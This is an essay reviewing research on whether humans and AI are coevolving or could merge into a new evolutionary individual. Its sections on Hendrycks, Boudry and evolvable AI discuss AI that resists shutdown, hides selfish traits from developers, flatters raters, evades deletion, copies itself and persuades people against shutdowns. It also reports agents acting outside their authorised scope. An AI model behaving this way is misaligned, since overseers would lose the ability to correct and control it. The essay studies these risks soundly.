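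The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that the two biologists see. AI already influences who meets whom, who gets a job and who gets an education. The biologists also point to feedback loops and to people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. In the future they describe, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub. They also warn that AI itself could begin to evolve by natural selection and become unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

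Hochberg says in the press release that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He adds that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, yet led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. He's right, but the stability belongs to the whole. A beehive is stable, and most of its members never reproduce. The history of transitions isn't very encouraging about what might happen to people who became parts of a larger individual.

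According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict whether the transition would be adaptive. They want people to study past transitions to steer this one towards cooperation while keeping human agency. These aims conflict if, as Hochberg says, the parts tend to lose their autonomy in such transitions.

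A single global AI also poses a difficulty, because selection requires differences. If everybody relies on the same system, human–AI combinations can't differ in their AI part, and there is only one whole with no rivals and no offspring. In Bownds's summary, a possible way round this is for different cultures to adopt different AI systems and for the resulting hybrids to compete. But Rainey had argued in 2023 that societies don't leave offspring societies the way beehives leave new colonies. One society replacing another seemed to him more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

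### A partner that people made themselves

The mitochondrion's ancestor had its own history before it entered its host, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026) discusses this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He calls a transition autogenic, or self-generated, if a lineage produces something new that later becomes a heritable part of a larger individual. He worries that people could easily overlook such a transition because the new part looks like a mere tool.

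Lineages constantly produce new things that mostly never become partners. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the copy can take on a new job, but it's still a gene in the same cell. Language is closer to AI, since children acquire it reliably and human society depends on it. Rainey's October 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality* calls language the prime example from culture, but notes that it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. The draft's nearest precedent inside the cell is the peroxisome, a small compartment that cells build from proteins encoded in the nucleus. It has no DNA and passes to daughter cells. No biological example in the draft combines an internal origin with interests of its own.

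Dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish have transmissible cancers, tumours that spread from one animal to another. Each cancer began with an ordinary body cell whose descendants escaped the body's controls and outlived it. Those cells have kept mutating and evolving as a separate population, harming their hosts. Something a lineage produces can therefore start to evolve separately from it, and even harm it.

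In work with bacteria, Rainey and colleagues found that mutant cells that exploited a simple group could also become part of its life cycle. Under the right conditions, they acted like the group's eggs or seeds and started new groups. AI's human origin doesn't settle whether it remains a product, breaks away or becomes part of a new individual.

Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might come together:

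| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI pair reproduce? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No; developers update it | No, apart from a borderline case | In the borderline case, institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI |
| Replicating AI | Yes, as lineages of its own | It could | AI lineages evolve and become reliably tied to people |
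| Inherited AI | Only by being copied for a child | Yes | Parents reliably pass their AI on to their children |

Persistent AI is the closest match to existing systems. Rainey says today's language models broadly fit the description because developers retrain them and carry improvements into the next version, which he compares to Lamarckian inheritance. Such a system can change which people flourish, and so how humans evolve, but the human and the AI have no descendants as a pair. The 2025 draft draws on the biologist W. Ford Doolittle's distinction between persistence and reproduction. Selection for persistence removes whatever doesn't last, whereas reproduction lets selection build up improvements in the combination over many generations.

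AI that copied itself with variation would evolve, and might then form partnerships with people, much as the archaeon and the bacterium did with each other. Whether AI systems have begun to evolve in this way is disputed. The partners' interests could diverge, so they would need a way to punish cheats or choose better partners. Engineers would still be designing some of these systems, which makes it hard to say what counts as reproduction.

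Inherited AI is a more general form of the 2023 proposal, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The AI only has to pass from parents to offspring so reliably that a child grows up as part of a human-AI pair descended from the parents' pair. It doesn't have to enter human eggs or sperm. He thinks this route, which makes an artefact hereditary, could have the same outcome as the replicating route, which brings in an independent partner.

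### Do human–AI pairs have offspring today?

Rainey's test is whether composites, each made up of a person and an AI, have a parent–offspring relation. Lewontin's conditions must hold for the composites themselves, so a pair must give rise to new pairs that resemble it. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper "does not predict that this will happen" and only clarifies how one could recognise it.

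A mother and daughter who use the same commercial chatbot don't pass the test. The daughter's chatbot resembles her mother's no more than it resembles a stranger's, because all of them run on the same model. If the service keeps notes on each user, those notes distinguish the mother and her chatbot from other pairs, but the daughter normally opens her own account and starts with no notes.

Handing down a phone comes closer to biological inheritance. Rainey points out that parents often pass on phones with their apps and information still on them, and that children with new devices often get their parents' subscriptions. But a child can delete the apps and install whatever their friends use.

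Rainey writes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies got their microbes strictly from their mothers and no microbes moved between people afterwards. Software, by contrast, moves between unrelated people all the time, so an app's spread doesn't depend on whether its users have children. The rules Rainey proposed in 2023 would require parents to pass on their AI, but they wouldn't stop children from replacing it. A government would probably have to forbid that too to make a person and their AI a firm unit of selection.

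There is also no evidence that selection favours some pairs of person and software over others. Rainey notes that phones already affect people's health and choice of partner, but he gives no measurements of whether people in some pairs have more children than people in others.

Businesses might meet the conditions sooner than families. Businesses vary and compete, but Rainey says they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules were stored in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new city, where it would recruit staff and run a similar business. If some of these businesses produced more copies than others, market competition would begin to select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects that such firms would select, train or keep people according to how well they complied with the system.

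He credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas on this point. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains that firms rarely copy themselves today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes so many resources. Copying a firm could take far fewer resources with AI agents, since they learn from human colleagues and can be copied with what they have learned. Schönfeldt's results are preliminary and theoretical.

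Existing franchises lack direct inheritance between outlets. A restaurant chain already opens outlets that closely resemble one another, but head office supplies the manual, so one outlet's improvements don't automatically pass to new outlets. Copying an outlet's AI system to a new outlet could carry those improvements over, and the new outlet would then descend from that particular older one.

This might make businesses reproduce, but it wouldn't change how their employees reproduce. Whether a cashier has children doesn't depend on whether her branch is copied, and the new branch hires strangers. Some ants raid other species' nests and carry off the young, which grow up to work for the raiders. These workers help the raiders' colonies multiply, yet the two species stay separate. Businesses that copied themselves and hired people as needed would be rather similar. The people would be replaceable,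 so this would be subordination more than fusion.

### The mitochondrion's position

The 2026 article warns against assuming that people would run any partnership they had started, as readers of the 2023 paper might. The 2025 draft doesn't contain this warning. Rainey writes that in every known transition the parts progressively lost their autonomy, and that in the eukaryotic cell they lost it unequally. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium came to supply the cell's energy.

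Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that begins a transition will end up in control. Once selection acts on the composite, it favours whatever arrangement leaves the most successors, regardless of where the parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate information and reproduction takes over regulation. In a human–AI composite this might be the AI, even though people made it, and people would then be like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

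The comparison with mitochondria best shows how control can shift without a struggle. The bacterium could lose a gene harmlessly once the nucleus supplied the same protein, but each loss made it harder to leave. People might likewise stop learning to find their way, keep accounts or judge an argument because an AI does it for them, and each lost skill would seem minor at the time. Human dependence is easier to reverse, though, because people can relearn a skill within a few years as long as teachers or textbooks remain, whereas a mitochondrion can't recover a deleted gene.

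The warning also applies only once selection acts on the human-AI composite, and by Rainey's own test that has not begun. People could lose control to AI long before then, or without any such transition, but the comparison with mitochondria would not explain that loss.

### Repeal, updates and slow generations

Institutions can withdraw the rules that keep a human and an AI together. A new government could repeal a law that made AI inheritance compulsory, and families could ignore the law. Rainey would reply that people will by then depend on the AI too much to want to stop. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with his view of human groups. He thinks groups could never hold together as units without harsh outside rules, because individuals would gain by breaking norms that demand sacrifice. Individuals might also gain by swapping an inherited assistant for a better one. His reply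 works only if the inherited AI serves its owner so well that nobody is tempted to swap it, and he doesn't explain why it would.

Another problem is that people change their AI systems many times in a lifetime. Parents could still pass on what their AI had learned, but changes that reach everybody at once would dilute this inheritance. Suppose a company's yearly update replaces 5 per cent of what remains of a child's inherited AI with material that is the same for all users. After 28 years, about when the child might become a parent, only 24 per cent of the inheritance would be left (0.95 to the power of 28). With updates of 20 per cent a year, less than 1 per cent would remain. Families' AI systems would become almost identical, so selection would have little to act on apart from the people.

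Human reproduction is slow. The red and green bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years. Rainey called these transitions "imminently realizable", and a government could impose his rules now, but selection would take a very long time to adapt people and AI to each other. Copied businesses would avoid the delay only because copying them doesn't depend on human reproduction.

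Published responses have mostly questioned the framing or added to it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's 2023 paper, describes that paper's line of enquiry as "more speculative" than the others and asks how anyone could assess guesses about a higher-level organism that may not exist. *Darwin in the machine* (2025) warns more generally about evolutionary analogies that class AI with living things, because they have political effects and influence how people treat machines. It calls for caution but doesn't rule out all such comparisons.

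*Cognition spaces* (2026) is more sympathetic to the idea, suggesting that human–AI pairs could become a new unit of selection over long periods. Its argument is based on memes, the ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind. For most of history, memes could survive only in human minds and institutions, which tied them to human interests. AI weakens that tie, so ideas that spread well but don't benefit people may gain more influence over how people think. This mechanism doesn't require parents and children, so it could work much faster than Rainey's, but it gives less reason to expect the pair to stay together.

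*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) is the most direct published commentary on Rainey and Hochberg, and Shi offers it as a supplement, not a rebuttal. Shi points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a single thinker, and ranks the ways in which people and AI work together. The lowest level is using a tool for one task. Next comes support for memory and planning, which is already common, and then stable routines in which each side's next step depends on the other's. At the highest level, which Shi lists as "not established", the person and the AI jointly maintain memories of events, use them across many kinds of task and revise them according to the person's goals.

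He also says that evidence for it would have to show a person's recollections changing the AI's records, and the AI's retrieval changing what the person later remembers or infers, with effects that carry over into other tasks. Neither kind of unity guarantees the other. A family could form a unit of selection with a simple device it handed down for centuries, even if the device played no part in the family's thinking. A woman could also share most of her thinking with an AI that her children never inherit.

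## Do AI systems evolve on a course of their own? The dispute since 2023

One of Rainey's routes to a human–AI individual starts with AI lineages that evolve by themselves. Whether such lineages exist matters even if humans and AI never merge, because coevolution requires each side to change partly on its own. If companies decide everything about the next AI model, AI has no course of its own, and people who adapt to it are adapting to other people's decisions.

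### Hendrycks's argument

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will favour AI systems that serve themselves, even if some developers build systems that don't. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Any population like that evolves by natural selection.
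3. Competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that could keep this selection in check.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The first step restates Lewontin's three conditions and is hard to dispute. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, so the systems vary. Engineers reuse data and training methods, so even a model they train from scratch resembles its predecessors. Rivals imitate the designs that sell.

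Hendrycks calls an AI system "selfish" if its behavior spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. A system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often meets this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts a system that helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well. The definition is broad enough to include a tractor that replaces farmhands, which makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming.

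Hendrycks also explains how harmful traits could spread. A company might have two AI systems, one that it can switch off easily and another that runs so much of its daily business that switching it off would be expensive. When the company cuts costs, it will probably keep the second. Systems that are hard to switch off could spread this way even if nobody asked for them and they have no desire to survive. Similarly, a firm that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" leaves it more options than a firm that tells it never to break the law, and may win business as a result.

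For the third step, Hendrycks points to the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are harder to understand. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems became more selfish, since an opaque system can be perfectly obedient.

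### What the conditions leave open

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It requires only that successive versions resemble each other, so no model has to give birth to another. In one form it reads:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*

Here *z* is a system's score on some trait, *w* is its number of successors, and *W* is the average number of successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors, and E is the average over all systems. The difference between the successors' score and their parent's is *d*.

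Suppose there are 100 AI systems. Half are easy to switch off and score 0, and half are hard to switch off and score 1. Companies build one successor from each easy system and three from each hard one. If the successors are exact copies, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If engineers also modify every successor of a hard system so that it scores a third less than its parent, the first term is still 0.25 but the second is −0.25, so the average stays at 0.5.

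Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. Hendrycks writes that once they do, the only remaining question is how intense the evolutionary pressure is. The example suggests that what engineers do between generations also matters. He answers that developers who remove selfish traits make their systems less competitive, and someone else will then build the more selfish version. But that is a claim about markets and regulation, and the equation can't show whether it is true.

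### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal sense is enough to show that AI evolves, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, but breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient because owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

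Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. They argue that AI systems are still fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that Darwinian evolution is a matter of degree, an idea they take from a later book by Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents, and the traits change in small steps. But AI developers borrow freely from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. A model built with one company's methods and another's published code has no obvious parent, which makes it harder to say which AI lineage is supposed to have a course of its own.

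A domesticated system need not be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also do not claim that markets always reward safety. Flying and nuclear power became much safer while companies competed, but regulators, customers and the threat of lawsuits all pushed those companies to improve safety. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are so hard to understand.

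They compare this obscurity to plant breeding before genetics, when breeders did not know how inheritance worked and potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. Selection was still not blind, because breeders controlled which plants reproduced, but they could get a trait they would have rejected. They could discard a poisonous variety once somebody fell ill, whereas an AI system that a country's banks depended on would be harder to discard.

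An intelligent system might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide any traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system hiding its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deceptive systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing the change and selecting against it. They don't deny that AI could deceive people in some other way, with catastrophic results.

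### Does a domesticated AI have goals?

If AI is domesticated, people largely set its course, but it might still have agency. Breeders have steered the sheepdog's lineage for centuries, yet a sheepdog still wants food and dislikes being left alone. A distinct evolutionary trajectory and separate agency can therefore each exist without the other. Irises have their own evolutionary course but no goals, and an AI system could conceivably have goals even if a company decided everything about its successors.

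Boudry and Friederich argue that a chess program has the goal of winning only in a figurative sense, because it has no conception of what it is or how it was trained. A system that understood its own situation would be closer to an agent in the human sense, and it would be selfish if it pursued its own continued existence regardless of what its designers wanted. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their situation.

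In the 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current systems have no interests to pursue. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but the genes behind the markings spread if the deception works. Boudry says that a language model gains no such benefit from misleading a user, and that a model nobody is using sits idle.

This claim seems too strong. Developers train models on people's ratings, and Hendrycks points out that raters reward what they believe to be true. If a flattering or misleading answer earns a higher rating, training strengthens whatever in the model produced it, and later models may inherit that. This is at least a weak version of the moth's feedback loop. Boudry's description of a machine that waits also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours on one instruction, although somebody still has to give the instruction.

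Boudry and Friederich consider one way AI might escape domestication without blind selection. An advanced system could plan its own successors, choosing which features to keep and which to drop. They find this less worrying as a source of evolved selfishness, because the system would use foresight. It would still be the clearest case of AI following a course of its own, because people would no longer decide how it changed.

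### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They expect such systems to emerge soon, and they distinguish two settings:

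| | Who chooses what reproduces? | What tends to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder scenario | People, who set the criteria and control copying | Whatever people select, along with any traits they fail to notice |
| Ecosystem scenario | Nobody; success at copying is what counts | Selfish replicators, including cheats and parasites |

The breeder scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and the ecosystem scenario is what they call going feral. Rainey's replicating route to fusion would need something like the ecosystem scenario to happen first.

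Small ecosystems already exist in simulations. In one called Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory and processing time, and some evolve into parasites that exploit the others. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts this as blind evolution, although it takes place in a sealed environment.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests each version. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the system as a step towards an ecosystem, partly because the agents also improve their ability to improve themselves. Boudry replies that people wrote the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He seems right about who does the selecting, but people no longer write the new versions, so the system has taken over one of the two jobs that Butler gave to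 the engineer.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, like Farmer and Belin, expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, partly because it could inherit what its predecessors had learned. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that evolvable AI could improve itself by design. These abilities would speed up change under either scenario, but they don't determine who directs it, since engineers can also pass on improvements and redesign a system.

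### Can breeders keep control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape a farmer's control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control animals. Each improvement could therefore narrow the cognitive gap that human control depends on.

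Boudry answers that people have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but it shows less about systems that write software or use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves.

*Evolvable AI* also objects that there is often no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to download. A company may select for obedience, a platform may later select for whatever keeps users watching or gets past filters, and an attacker may select for offensive ability. Boudry points out that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that every lineage will develop the same bad trait. He blames the harm from an addictive AI product on the people seeking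 to profit from it, as with cigarettes.

The disagreement here is partly about what counts as choosing. The people who run a platform may keep whichever version holds users' attention longest without ever examining how it does so. They set the criterion, so selection isn't blind in Boudry's sense, but nobody chose the trait that spreads. Darwin called this kind of selection "unconscious" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. If AI is acquiring a course of its own anywhere today, it is more likely to be through this kind of selection than among machines that have escaped human control.

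Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeders could go wrong, because they can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests will miss some rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says that breeders have always worked this way. The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by not using a technology. Neither point helps establish how close AI is to evolving without human control.

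Both sides agree that fighting such AI with imperfect measures would be dangerous. Suppose defenders delete 99 per cent of ordinary copies in every round but only half the copies of an evasive variant, and all survivors then multiply at the same rate. If one copy in 10,000 is evasive at first, about 0.5 per cent are evasive after one round, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. AI systems would evolve like this only if they were already copying themselves and passing on their differences.

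Boudry expects an escape to lead to a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. But he and Friederich had listed most computer viruses as things that replicate without a source of variation, so the history of those viruses is weak evidence of how well defenders would do against copies that evolve. Intelligence may not be decisive either. Szathmáry's institute notes in its statement that the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates mammals.

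Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep central, absolute control of AI reproduction. Boudry supports a narrower measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Absolute control would be hard to combine with open-weight models, since a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. If people controlled every act of copying and did it well, AI would be a domesticated population that followed the human course instead of one of its own.

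### Would this be a major transition?

Szathmáry helped introduce the idea of major transitions in evolution, large changes in how life stores information or organises itself. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks discusses whether evolvable AI would be another such transition. He counts only seven or eight in almost four billion years.

Brooks thinks AI systems already meet the basic conditions for evolution. He sees some resemblance to earlier major transitions, because AI systems are growing more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it unclear what counts as one AI. But similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so he doesn't think the changes in AI show a major transition yet.

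He names two developments that would count as a transition. One is a new realm of intelligent life, which would make AI more separate from people. The other is a symbiosis of humans and machines that produced a new kind of individual, which would make AI less separate.

### Who builds the next model?

Anthropic says that its Claude models now write most of the company's code. The claim is self-reported, and writing code is only one part of building a model.

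If the account is right, AI now supplies much of the variation from which developers choose, but that doesn't mean AI also does the choosing. Claude's contribution is compatible with domestication as long as Anthropic's staff set the aims of the research and decide which model to release. Their control weakens, however, if there are too many variants for them to review and AI also recommends which ones to choose.

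AI also depends on people because it is trained on human text and human ratings. Boudry thinks the text explains much of the apparent deception in language models, since a model trained on many stories about scheming machines will continue such a story convincingly. If so, some behaviour that looks like an AI pursuing its own ends is copied from people. But selection can favour a copied trait as easily as a new one. AI could also become less dependent on people if AI systems produced more of the text and ratings.

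In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Such behaviour shows that an agent can choose means nobody selected for it, so its operators can't fully predict what it will do from the instructions they gave it. It doesn't show that the agent has lasting goals of its own, because an agent can overstep its limits while pursuing its assigned task. It also doesn't show that later models inherit the behaviour because it helps AI to spread. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

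### What would count as a separate course

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes those features, such as rewriting or further training.
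- Some versions do better than others, whether on a test, in a market or at avoiding removal.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

A company could run a system with all five properties on its own servers and choose which versions survive. The list can therefore be used to identify systems that could evolve, but not who would direct their evolution. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which version descends from which, and those records could provide evidence of who directs it.

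The most direct evidence that AI systems evolve on a course of their own would be a trait that spread because it helped them get copied, even though neither developers nor users wanted it. One popular model with an unwanted habit would not be enough, since the habit might be an accident of its training. Records would have to show that versions with more of the trait left more successors over several generations. The evidence would be stronger if the trait kept spreading after developers began to select against it.

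Developers could also change the human influences and see whether the lineage changed with them. If successive models kept developing in the same direction despite changes in their training text, raters and tests, the cause would probably lie on the AI side. But it might still be something people had left unchanged, such as the basic training method, so developers would have to vary that too.

AI systems that planned their own successors would need a different test, because traits would not have to spread by outcompeting those of rival copies. Investigators would compare what the systems chose with what people had asked for. If the systems' criteria explained the next generation better than the developers' did, and the developers could no longer overrule the systems, AI would have a course of its own. If the developers could overrule them but never did, it would be much harder to say whether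 the course was the AI's or the developers'.

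## Plans for a lasting partnership and the argument that humans lose influence, 2025 and 2026

People are adapting to AI whether or not AI systems have begun to evolve by themselves, and several researchers have proposed ways to turn this adaptation into a lasting partnership. They expect people to change along with AI but keep some kind of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could gradually lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled, because the economy, culture and the state would no longer depend on people.

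### Values that humans and AI would set together

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Training on human ratings won't work if people can't understand the answers they rate. One alternative is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, GPT-4 still showed much of its ability when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model could deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligent one might see no reason to keep learning from a weaker one.

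Their own framework has two parts. In the first, external oversight, automated tests look for places where an AI's values depart from people's, explain the cause and correct it, and humans make the final decision. In the second, intrinsic alignment, developers give the AI a sense of self and empathy, so that it avoids harming people because it understands what harm is. Developers would have to start while AI is still controllable, much as parents teach a young child.

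Oversight and intrinsic alignment each make up for a weakness in the other. An AI that is good at working out what people think can use that skill to help or deceive them, so it needs oversight. An AI that only follows rules may fail in situations its rules don't cover. The evidence for intrinsic alignment is preliminary and consists mainly of experiments in which artificial agents used their own experience to model another's situation and put the other's interests first.

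Zeng and colleagues also expect human values to change under their framework. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans and AI would therefore design the values of a "sustainable symbiotic society" together. Under the draft principles, people would respect AI's privacy and adapt their laws, AI would ensure safety and accept constraints, and both would respect each other's autonomy. The joint design would begin only when AI reached roughly human level, since earlier systems couldn't take part.

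Humans decide until then, but it is hard to say who decides afterward. Suppose people and AI disagree about whether an AI system may refuse a shutdown. If people have the last word, the AI only makes suggestions, but if the AI has an equal say, people no longer make the ultimate decision. The AI might also persuade people over many years that shutdowns are wrong, and they would then freely decide in its favour. That might be moral progress, like the rejection of slavery, or successful manipulation, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how to tell the two apart. They admit that nothing guarantees a superintelligence would live in harmony with people.

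### Who adapts to whom

*Position* (2024) divides alignment into two processes, "Aligning AI to Humans" and "Aligning Humans to AI". The second phrase can cover very different kinds of adaptation. A radiologist who learns which scans a program tends to misread gains some control over the program. She would also be adapting to AI if she stopped ordering the scans it can't read, but she would be letting the program narrow her practice.

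*Co-Alignment* (2025) reports tests of a method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, in which both partners adapt as they work. Ways of communicating that the partners developed themselves performed 84 per cent better than ones designed by hand, and robustness in unfamiliar conditions rose by 23 per cent. However, these were controlled tests with surrogates in place of human subjects, so they do not show how much real people would adapt or whether they would welcome it.

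The method limits adaptation with a "KL budget", a cap on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose a doctor recommends surgery to half her patients with a certain condition, and to 60 per cent after working with an AI. The divergence is about 0.02. If she had moved to 80 per cent, it would be about 0.19. A budget of 0.05 would allow the first change but not the second.

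The budget's effect depends heavily on where the measurement starts. If the budget reset every year, the doctor could move from 50 to 60 per cent, then to 70 and then to 80, and each step would use less than 0.03. She would still reach the level the budget was meant to prevent. Somebody also has to choose the size of the budget, and *Co-Alignment* leaves open how much influence AI should have on human thinking.

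### Chakraborty's conditional mutualism

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, wants to replace obedience, the ideal behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with "conditional mutualism under governance", a relationship in which both sides gain. People would get help with memory, prediction and physical work, and AI would get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. It is conditional because either side could start to exploit the other unless governance prevents it. Chakraborty argues that coexistence with AI is stable under conditions similar to those for coexistence between species, but doesn't claim that AI is literally another species.

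The mathematical model has three layers, and gives every human and every AI system a number in each:

- The physical number stands for secure resources.
- The psychological number stands for trust or compatibility.
- The social number stands for legitimacy.

Each AI system also has a fourth number for its freedom to develop, so two people and one AI system would need ten numbers. Within each layer, connected agents affect one another, so distrust, for example, can spread through a network.

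In the model, humans and AI affect each other through supply and demand. For each pair of a person and an AI, the model compares what the AI supplies with what the person wants, and what the person supplies with what the AI needs. It averages the two matches and multiplies the result by the amount of contact. But the matches depend on the mix of goods and very little on the quantity, so an AI that supplies a tenth of the help a person wants scores nearly as well as one that supplies all of it. If the AI gets everything it needs and gives the person nothing useful, the pair can still score about 0.5 out of 1, and both sides still benefit in the equations.

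All these numbers together make up the state *x*, which changes like this:

change in *x* = *b* − *Ax* − *νx*³

Here *b* is outside support, and the last term limits runaway growth. *A* combines the other influences, each with its own weight:

*A* = self-regulation + governance + conflict − mutual benefit

Chakraborty proves that if *A* is positive definite, the system has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Positive definiteness roughly requires the first three influences to outweigh mutual benefit.

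A version with one human number *h*, one AI number *r* and no growth limit shows what the theorem promises:

- change in *h* = 1 − (1 + *g*)*h* + *kr*
- change in *r* = 1 − (1 + *g*)*r* + *kh*

The strength of governance is *g*, and the strength of mutual benefit is *k*. The model's two variables settle at fixed values if 1 + *g* is greater than *k*. When *k* = 0.8, both settle at 5 without governance (*g* = 0) and at about 0.83 with *g* = 1. When *k* = 1.2, they do not settle without governance and can grow indefinitely, but with *g* = 1 both settle at 1.25.

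Governance makes this system stable by pulling both numbers, including the human one, towards zero. In the full model, conflict enters *A* with the same sign as governance, so more conflict also makes the condition easier to meet. The theorem guarantees that the system will settle, but it could settle at a point where people are badly off. Chakraborty also claims that an equilibrium exists when the condition fails. The proof requires the growth limit to apply to every number, but the model's definitions apply it only to AI development.

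In Chakraborty's model, each number belongs to either humans or AI from the start, and no equation can merge the two sides, so the model can't test whether humans and AI would stay separate. Chakraborty derives the equation from one score for the whole system, which rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and falls with conflict. Every number changes in the direction that raises this shared score fastest, so neither side has aims of its own.

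The simulations use a simpler version with four numbers, for human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. They compare three governance regimes:

| Measure | Governed mutualism | No governance | Too much governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence index | 0.991 | 0.320 | 0.352 |
| Domination index | 0.000 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Conflict | 0.060 | 0.374 | 0.207 |
| Recovery time | 23.2 | 41.4 | 67.8 |

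Without governance, AI gains at people's expense. Too much governance prevents this but suppresses AI development and makes the system fragile. The overgoverned system takes 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance, while the well-governed system recovers from shocks in 4.0 to 7.4. But the coexistence index counts AI development as a benefit, so heavy restrictions on AI lower the score partly by definition.

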